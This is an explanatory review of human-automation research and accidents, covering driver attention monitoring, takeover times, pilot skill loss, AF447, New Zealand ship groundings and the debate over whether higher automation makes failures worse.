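Train driving can involve long periods with few decisions even without automation, so studying it helps separate the effect of low demand from the effect of trusting a machine. In 2012 Naomi Dunn and Ann Williamson had people drive one of two monotonous routes in a train simulator that differed only in how much thinking they required. Performance suffered badly on the less demanding route, but a fairly small increase in demand protected it for a long time. Young and Stanton's theory would predict this, although the extra work may simply have kept people interested.

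On 9 November 2016, a tram overturned on a sharp bend at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, killing seven passengers. It had entered the bend at about 73 km/h, where the limit was 20 km/h. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness of the driving task temporarily while workload was low, possibly in a microsleep. The driver was controlling the tram by hand, so trust in automation cannot explain the lapse. The tram had a safety device that would stop it if the driver let go of the controller, but a driver can keep hold of the controller without paying attention.

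### The Tempe test vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with software that used AI to recognise objects. The operator supervising it from behind the wheel had driven the same route in automated mode more than 70 times.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. It repeatedly changed its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time. It therefore did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops. The system did not warn the operator until about 0.2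 seconds before impact. This was a clear case of under-engaged automation, because for more than five seconds the software gave no indication that it could not consistently classify an object ahead.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator spent about a third of the trip looking down, then looked up roughly a second before the collision. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in automated mode, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It seldom reviewed the recordings from the cameras inside its cars. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators in real time.

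The operator was a professional whose only job was to watch, so knowing about the duty to supervise was clearly not enough to keep the operator watching. The crash is weaker evidence about how attention fails, because a single case cannot show whether the operator would have watched well for the first few hours of testing, or whether a second person would have noticed the pedestrian.

### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

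Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

In San Antonio on 24 February, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 120 km/h hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, and the Honda's driver died. Another car had swerved around the Honda moments before. In the last five seconds, the Mach-E's driver kept looking at the centre screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and looked ahead for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The driver told police that the screen had been showing directions to a charging station.

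Above 105 km/h (65 mph), the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this limit to avoid false braking, because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles. Emergency braking was still available, but it requires strong combined evidence from the camera and radar. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond in such conditions. The owner's manual contained general warnings but did not mention the 105 km/h threshold. A driver who had often felt the car slow behind moving traffic could reasonably have expected it to slow in this case too.

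In the Philadelphia crash on 3 March, the Ford was travelling at about 117 km/h in a 72 km/h work zone. It hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The NTSB attributed the crash to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably from a phone. It found that overreliance on the automation contributed to the distraction in both crashes. The evidence for this is weaker in the Philadelphia crash, because an impaired, speeding driver might also have crashed without automation.

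The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set cruising speeds up to 20 mph above the limit. Ford replied that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*), but that does not answer the NTSB's main criticism, which is about how Ford designed the system. Shepardson reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had three investigations of BlueCruise pending at the time.

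The two crashes do not show how dangerous the system is overall. Ford says drivers have covered a billion miles hands-free with it (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). But calculating a crash rate requires a complete count of crashes, which nobody has. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a post on an owners' forum. US carmakers must report serious crashes that involve partial automation, and Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports, largely because its cars transmit crash data automatically. The NTSB concluded that the national database is probably incomplete.

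### Checking that the driver is paying attention

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring their eyes with a camera or measuring small forces on the steering wheel. BlueCruise uses the camera in hands-free mode. If the driver looks away from the road for more than five continuous seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look back, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to a crawl or a stop. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, the car also gives a visual warning after 15 seconds without steering input.

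A forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the camera system's five-second timer, so a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and ahead for 0.2 would have their eyes off the road 96% of the time and never receive a warning. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes*. The system issued no alerts in the last five seconds and classified the driver as attentive. The camera also could not distinguish between watching the road and looking at a phone held in front of it, which may have mattered in the Philadelphia crash.

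The NTSB asked Ford to make its system add up short distractions over a longer period. One published method, the AttenD algorithm, gives the driver a two-second allowance that runs down while they look away and refills while they look ahead. The system warns them when it runs out. In San Antonio, the allowance would have run out at least 2.2 seconds before impact, even if it had been full five seconds before impact. That would have been too late to stop from 120 km/h, which takes almost four seconds of hard braking, but the driver might have been able to slow down or swerve. If the driver had already been glancing at the screen in the same way before those five seconds, the warning would have come sooner.

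A stricter limit also means more warnings for drivers who are reading a road sign or checking a mirror, unless the software allows for such glances. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car displays treat a single glance of more than two seconds as distracting, but Vasta and Biondi note that the agency developed them for manual driving. Nobody has established what the limit should be when the car is steering.

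UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets rules for systems of this kind in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. The car must monitor the driver's engagement and prompt a driver who looks away to watch the road again within five seconds. If the driver does not respond, the warnings must escalate and the car must eventually stop. The car must also block drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention from using the system again. Ford's limit is also five seconds, so how much better these systems work will depend on what they count as looking back at the road. The United States has no equivalent requirement. When IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems in 2024, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise.

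Recalls have had uncertain results. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added checks on when drivers could use Autopilot. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update was enough, because some updated cars had since crashed.

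Prompts can also become over-intrusive. In an IIHS field study published in 2024, 14 people drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the car to detect. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated fell by almost two-thirds, partly because drivers had learned the warning sequence. They took their hands off the wheel and did other things, then responded in time to stop the warnings. A quick response to a prompt may therefore show only that the driver has learned to dismiss it.

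Even a driver who follows every prompt may fail to act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, much as a swerving car had revealed the Honda in San Antonio. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Shifting attention to another task cannot explain these crashes. Reduced attentional capacity might, but the researchers thought the drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Partly because cameras and steering sensors cannot detect that expectation, some researchers would rather return part of the driving to the driver from time to time.

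## Taking back control when automation stops or fails

The test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it did not take over in time. To resume manual control, an operator has to notice that something has changed, understand the situation again, choose a response, carry it out and stabilise the vehicle or process. These steps can overlap, as when a driver grabs the wheel before working out what an alarm means.

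In an announced handover, the automation signals that it is reaching its limits and prompts the operator to take over. In a silent failure, it stops handling the situation without signalling, and the operator has to detect this from the instruments or the vehicle's behaviour. The Ford in San Antonio failed silently in this sense.

### Regaining the picture

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on what happens to operators who are out of the loop when automation fails. People solved car-navigation problems with an expert system, which is software that applies rules to recommend a choice. Depending on the condition, they worked without the system, took advice from it, shared the decision with it, or had it make every decision for them. Then the system failed, and they had to carry on alone.

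After the failure, people who had been using full automation were slow to decide. Their situation awareness was also poorer in one respect. They understood less of what the basic facts meant for the choice of route, although they knew those facts about as well as people who had worked by hand. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If so, making operators look at their displays more often will not be enough to keep them ready. However, participants in the experiment only made decisions and did not have to bring a moving vehicle under control.

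### How long drivers take

Driving researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 mean times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Only five of the experiments used real cars. The means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry.

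The table shows how much the mean changed when experimenters varied one condition and kept the others the same.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available before the automation's limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
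| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Receiving a request, compared with only seeing the event | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal are each based on five or fewer studies. In the first row, drivers with more time respond later because they don't need to hurry, so a long takeover time may reflect motivation rather than ability. The effect of a second takeover suggests that experiments underestimate real delays, since participants may take over several times in an hour while car owners may go months without having to.

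*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that suits all situations. It cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. The drivers were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times do not apply to someone watching a film.

Liang and colleagues also warn against designing for the average, because a minority of drivers take much longer. In one experiment they cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for reaction times, one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 10.3. In a 2020 presentation of the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang pointed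 out that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Average takeover times also leave out drivers who never respond, because they have no time to record.

### Why a quick reaction is not enough

At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second, so a driver who takes three seconds to respond has travelled 108 metres before doing anything. Braking to a stop at 9 metres per second squared takes another 72 metres. If T is the takeover time, v the speed and a the deceleration, the warning time needed to stop before a stationary obstacle is

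B = T + v/(2a).

For this driver it is 5 seconds. One who needs 7.8 seconds to respond requires a warning 9.8 seconds ahead.

The formula assumes that the driver brakes fully and at once, and that braking is the right response. But researchers stop timing at the first deliberate input, which may be as little as turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. According to studies that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers get their hands back on the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, probably because this is largely a reflex. How quickly they do it shows little about whether they know what is going on.

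In a simulator experiment published in 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that simulator drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car travels well over a kilometre in that time. The estimate is based on how much the car wandered in its lane, and most of that driving may have been safe, but a driver who met a second obstacle during this time would still be adjusting.

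### Hand-flying and the thinking that goes with it

Bainbridge expected operators' manual skills to fade while machines did the work. For pilots, those skills include scanning the instruments, moving the controls, keeping track of where the aircraft is, working out what comes next and recognising faulty readings. In a 1971 study, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their well-learned hand-eye skills, but mental skills such as remembering procedures had deteriorated significantly.

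Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether the same is true of pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to conventional automation. They put 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different parts of its automation. When the pilots hand-flew a route the computer had worked out, they made few serious errors. They did worst on speed during the missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot abandons a landing. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

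The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer, or when the experimenters introduced faulty instruments and disabled the warnings that would have identified them.

| Error | Pilots who made it |
|---|---|
| Set the wrong final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Misjudged the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
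| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |
| Left the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Left the assigned heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
| Triggered a stall warning with faulty airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot navigated without making any of the errors the researchers were looking for. Nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong when an instrument failed, so their difficulty came after they noticed the failure. When the altimeter was faulty, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were faulty, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

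About every two minutes while pilots flew, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that following the flight closely while the automation flies may preserve pilots' mental skills. But the correlation does not show this, since easily distracted people might navigate badly even if they had never used a flight computer.

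The experimenters also had no record of how well these pilots flew before they came to depend on automation, so they could not measure any decline directly. The pilots had also practised some tasks more than others. Eleven at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, while none practised navigating by beacon alone. Most still flew acceptably without the flight director, which shows pilots how to move the controls, even though only two practised without it. This is the stronger evidence that hand-eye skills last.

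A larger test gives more reason to worry about hand-flying. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported how precisely 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings and get little practice, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations. Pilots may keep the basic skill but become less precise, which could matter when the aircraft needs delicate handling.

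### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigator, traces the accident to ice crystals that blocked the airspeed probes. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. The captain was resting outside the cockpit, and two co-pilots were flying.

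The co-pilot who was flying said he had the controls almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected. This was an excellent takeover by the measure used in driving experiments. But he also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds and made large movements to the left and right. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. According to the BEA timeline, the stall warning began sounding continuously 46 seconds after the disconnection. The co-pilot applied full power and kept pulling the nose up.

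About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three airspeed displays were working again and agreed. By then the crew's main problem was the aircraft's path. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. It stopped because the aircraft was flying so slowly and at such a steep angle to the air that the computers treated their measurements as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down later, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. The crew could easily have taken this to mean that lowering the nose was making things worse. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

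The BEA attributed the excessive control movements to startle and emotional shock, and FlightGlobal reported its finding that a lack of training in high-altitude handling had amplified them. The recorders captured what the pilots did and said, but the investigators had to infer the role of startle. More practice of the usual kind might not have been enough, since training records show that all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–09 training season. The crew noticed the failure at once, as most of Casner's pilots did, but did not manage to interpret it or connect the missing speeds with the right procedure.

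### Two ships that stayed on autopilot

The Airbus crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but in two groundings in 2024, the crews of New Zealand ships tried to steer while a conventional autopilot still had control.

The navy ship HMNZS *Manawanui* was surveying the sea near a reef in Samoa on 5 October, heading towards land at about 6 knots. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, the crew tried to turn right, but the ship held its course because it was still on autopilot. They ordered more and more power and then full astern, but the thrusters kept pushing the ship forwards. It hit the reef at 10.7 knots, a little over three minutes after the first attempt to turn. Nobody switched off the autopilot until almost ten minutes later. Everyone aboard survived, but the ship sank.

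In RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024), which covers the inquiry's interim findings, the head of the navy explained that the crew thought a thruster had failed. This diagnosis was mistaken, but it should still have led them to the right action, because the drill for a thruster failure begins with taking the ship out of autopilot. The court found that they did not do this. The officer supervising on the bridge had not completed all the thruster training, and neither that officer nor the captain held the required endorsement for the ship. The officer steering did hold one, so the qualification was not enough to prevent the mistake.

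The crew of the ferry *Aratere* knew the autopilot was on but could not get control back from it. On 21 June, shortly after leaving Picton, an officer pressed a button to start a 3-degree turn. The ship had already passed the place for that turn, so the autopilot began the next one, a 34-degree turn that took the ferry towards the shore. The master on duty noticed after 31 seconds and told the helmsperson to steer by hand.

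The final report of New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) explains why this failed. The company had replaced the steering controls a few weeks earlier. The old system transferred control at any rudder angle, but the new one passed control to the wheel only if the wheel and the autopilot were commanding rudder angles within 2 degrees of each other, or if someone held the takeover button down for five seconds. The crew pressed the button repeatedly, but nobody knew about either condition, and the system gave no clear indication of why control had not transferred.

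The rule about matching angles existed because a sudden difference could make the ship swerve. In this emergency, however, it meant that the helmsperson had to turn the wheel towards the shore to match the autopilot's command. The problem had not become apparent during the ferry's 83 crossings with the new controls because crews normally lined them up before a transfer.

About a minute after the master noticed the wrong turn, the crew switched to a separate set of levers that bypassed the autopilot, and the rudders moved. The ferry still ran aground about 45 seconds later, but none of the 48 people aboard were injured. TAIC concluded that crew members trained in the new procedure would very likely have regained control in time. A technician had given a different master a five-minute handover, and that master had then passed it on to the crew informally.

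### Earlier requests and better displays

Cars can request a takeover earlier. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that let drivers stop watching the road on motorways, a car must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop by itself. If the driver does not respond, it must intensify the request within 4 seconds. Earlier reviews discussed by Zhang and colleagues suggested that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seems adequate. About one in 100 of the older drivers in the example above would still miss a 10-second deadline, so the car's ability to stop safely by itself is as important as the length of the warning.

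A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. With a good map, it can identify the end of a suitable road from that distance, but it may not detect debris or a stopped vehicle until much later. The car has to handle these hazards itself, because changing the wording or sound of the warning would not give the driver more time.

A takeover request can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers get more time than they need, but worsen when they get too much extra time, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer, so that an alert driver doesn't get the same long warning as one who is reading. But their review describes the relationship only in general terms, so designers can't use it to determine how large the buffer should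 be. The car would also have to predict the slow responses that matter most.

Staged requests, which warn people before asking them to take over, are a simpler option. In 2017 Remo van der Heiden and colleagues tested sounds that warned simulator drivers well before the request to take over. Drivers stopped using their phones earlier and looked at the road more before the handover. An early warning gives people time to regain awareness of the situation before they have to act, but if too many warnings lead to nothing, people could start to ignore them.

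Displays can help operators choose a response. Lutz Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers steered more consistently around an obstacle when a simulated windscreen display marked a safe path in green. When it marked the danger area in red, more of them braked. Neither display made them respond faster, so measuring only takeover time would have missed the benefit. A green path also requires the automation to identify a safe route, and the driver may have had to take over because it could not.

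Operators also need to see who or what has control. After another faulty transfer of control on the *Aratere* in July 2025, the manufacturer widened the permitted difference in rudder angle from 2 to 15 degrees and added the system's status to the screen. On the night of the grounding, the autopilot had first applied 9 degrees of rudder, so the wider limit would probably have let a helmsperson take over with the wheel centred. The transfer would still have failed if the helmsperson had first turned the wheel hard away from the shore, which is a natural reaction. A status message could at least have shown why control had not transferred.

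### Practice and surprise

Regulators have responded to fading skills by asking for more manual practice. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in normal service when conditions allowed, as well as in training. Since 2019 it has also required US airline pilots to train for full stalls, unreliable airspeed, and departures and arrivals flown by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results support regular hand-flying. Casner's simulator results suggest that hand-flying alone will not be enough if the computer still does all the navigation and fault-finding, so pilots should practise those too.

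International rules require ships' crews to practise emergency steering at least every three months. The *Aratere* crew had not yet done so with the new controls, which had been in service for only three weeks. When equipment changes, crews need the drill before they sail again, even if they did one recently.

Rehearsing an expected failure may not prepare people for a real one. In 2013 Casner and colleagues had 18 airline pilots deal with stalls and other emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when the events happened as they did in training, but less appropriately and much less consistently when the events were unexpected. This may be why pilots in the 2014 study who said they practised puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed.

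The BEA called for more realistic exercises after the Air France crash, according to the magazine Flying. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested one way of providing them in 2018. They trained two groups of ten pilots to handle control problems in a simulator, one with predictable exercises and the other with varied, unpredictable ones. The second group did better in a later surprise test. The study was small and did not show whether the advantage lasts until the next annual training session. Simulator training also cannot reproduce the fear of a real emergency, but varying the exercises costs little when airlines already pay for simulator time.

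## Whether more automation makes failures worse

Training can prepare operators for an automation failure, but how hard the failure is to handle also depends on how much designers automate. Wickens and other human-factors researchers expect a trade-off, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls. But when the automation fails, performance suffers more, because the operator has lost situation awareness.

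*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment in which people guided a simulated NASA robotic arm past a hazard, using three camera views. They steered by hand alone, by hand with an on-screen line marking the correct path, or with a conventional autopilot that followed the line. The more the system did, the faster and more accurately they worked. On the seventh trial, wrong coordinates sent the line and the autopilot into a table, and the hazard warning also failed. Performance was then worst with the autopilot. The line alone had helped on earlier trials and did little harm when it was wrong.

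### When the trade-off is worth making

Whether a higher degree of automation is worth having depends on how often it fails, as an example with invented numbers shows. With low automation, an average case costs 10 units of loss if all goes well and 50 if the automation fails. With high automation, the figures are 6 and 250. If f is the share of cases in which the automation fails, the average losses are

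low automation: 10(1 − f) + 50f = 10 + 40f

high automation: 6(1 − f) + 250f = 6 + 244f.

The two average losses are equal when f = 4/204, or about 2%. High automation has a lower average loss if it fails in 1% of cases (8.4 against 10.4), but a higher one if it fails in 5% (18.2 against 12).

More generally, if high automation saves g in each routine case and adds h to the loss from each failure, the break-even point is

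f = g / (g + h).

Low automation can be the better choice even when the automation is highly reliable, because h can be far larger than g. If the automation fails once in 10,000 cases, low automation is better when h is more than about 10,000 times g. The ratio could easily be that large if h is a fatal accident and g is a few seconds saved.

### The 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of conventional automation. They ranked the systems within each experiment using the four stages of a task, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Other things being equal, a system ranked higher if it did more of the work within a stage or also took on a later stage. Manual work ranked lowest. This method cannot rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against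 one that does a little at a later stage, but none of the experiments required that comparison.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results as well and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, for each experiment. Without ties it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated system scored higher and D the number in which it scored lower. A value of 1 means that the score always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 that it always fell. The table gives the averages across experiments.

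| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 |
| Main task by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These correlations measure how consistently the outcomes changed, not how much they changed. An experiment with only two conditions can score only 1, 0 or −1, and a small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one. A designer therefore cannot get the g and h needed for the break-even calculation from them.

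The routine benefit is well supported. The harm after a failure is less certain, since five of the nine experiments found it, three found practically no relation and one found the opposite. The tests were also one-tailed, so they could detect only effects in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, only the routine benefit on the main task would be significant at the 5% level. The fall in workload was not significant even on the one-tailed test. Its published p-value of 0.056 looks too low, because the t-statistic of −1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to about 0.11.

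Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. They suggested that people who choose their own actions understand the situation better and so are more prepared to take over. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from Manzey's research group. Designers have good reason to test whether this boundary matters, but two experiments are too few to support a figure as precise as −0.90.

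In an earlier experiment, the harm arose at a later stage. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people carry out a changing control task. The person and the computer divided up monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out in various ways. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but this made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed. When the computer chose the option, workload was lower and situation awareness higher, but performance improved only slightly. Generating options jointly worked worse than leaving it to either the person or the computer.

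For this experiment, the meta-analysis recorded a correlation close to zero between the degree of automation and recovery. It also recorded a strong rise in workload with automation, which is hard to reconcile with the lower workload that Endsley and Kaber reported when the computer made the choice. Ranking whole systems by degree of automation can evidently hide the effect of automating one particular function.

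### Expert crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning noted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Routine performance improved with automation in one of the four, worsened in another and did not change in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and the meta-analysis recorded no relation between automation and that performance.

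In the presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed two experiments from 2002 on software that automated parts of a nuclear plant's written procedures. In the first, at a simulator of the French utility EDF, automation made routine work more efficient, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the software, so the experiment is limited evidence that automation can bring this benefit without the expected harm. They were also mostly engineers, although a table in the presentation lists them as licensed operators.

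The dispute centres on the second experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight licensed crews of three in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the working of a whole plant. The crews used the procedure software at four degrees of automation, from manual upwards. In each scenario, they first tested the pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown followed, involving the same valve again. Each time, the crew was supposed to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant losing coolant.

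The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how fast or how well crews dealt with the stuck valve. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But operators reported more difficulty working with the more automated versions and staying in the loop.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the degree of automation can be measured in a real plant. In a 1998 experiment, plant experts had classified six scenarios as high or low in automation. When the two researchers later tried to reproduce the classification by counting and timing the actions of automatic devices, they could get almost any answer, depending on the formula. Several airlines had a similar problem, according to an FAA working group. They started with fixed levels of cockpit automation but dropped them because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic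 throttle and other functions in ways that do not form a single scale.

### The objections and the answers

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the valve had failed while the procedure software still worked. A proper test would have made the software stop working or suggest a wrong step. Working software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so a higher degree of automation does not necessarily do harm in that situation.

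Jamieson and Skraaning later explained that the stuck valve prevented the software from going on to the next step, so from the crew's point of view the automation had stopped helping. However, software that halts at an unmet condition may help the crew find the problem. The robotic arm's autopilot carried on in the wrong direction, which is much harder to notice. The nuclear result therefore provides little evidence about crews whose software gives wrong advice.

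Wickens and colleagues also correctly pointed out that the second experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. The EDF experiment measured both, but its participants were not the expert crews on which the challenge depends.

Another objection was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied that calculating an experiment's statistical power from its own results is a questionable practice. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the power of this analysis at 94%. That makes a large effect less likely, but power depends on the assumed effect size, and adding scenarios with the same kind of crew is not equivalent to adding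 crews. A non-significant result also does not establish that there is no effect. A Bayesian analysis could measure how strongly the data favour no effect over one of a stated size.

The two sides also disagree about situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important certain plant readings were, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the meta-analysis also relied on indirect evidence of awareness, such as operators failing to notice the automation's mistakes. They are right that this is a double standard, but their own measure is still flawed, because ratings collected after a scenario cannot show what the crew understood when the valve stuck.

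Wickens and colleagues wanted to give more weight to the operators' own reports, which did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the operators might have reported this because they were unfamiliar with the software or disliked automation. Either could be true, but experienced operators may also notice a loss of control before it affects their performance. In a plant where serious failures are rare, such reports deserve follow-up.

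### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve grew into a wider one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define failure either too narrowly or too broadly. On a narrow definition, automation fails only when it breaks down itself. MCAS, the 737 MAX software, would then not count, because it worked as programmed on a false sensor reading. Skraaning and Jamieson distinguished three groups:

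- Elementary failures, such as a loss of power or a programming error that disables a function.
- Systemic failures, in which connected parts produce a bad result together, as when a faulty sensor misleads working software.
- Breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as a hidden mode of operation.

Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a different classification but agreed that operators regard any loss of automated support as a failure, whatever the technical cause. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to broaden the research to how a whole system of several people and machines responds. Skraaning and Jamieson resisted this because a definition that covers every bad outcome would be very hard to test in an experiment.

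In the same exchange, Endsley disagreed with Wickens and colleagues and accepted that the stuck valve represented many real automation failures. But Endsley rejected the conclusion that the lumberjack effect does not apply to complex work. Every scenario contained a stuck valve, so crews would have expected one after the first. Working through a checklist with no competing task was also less likely to leave them out of the loop.

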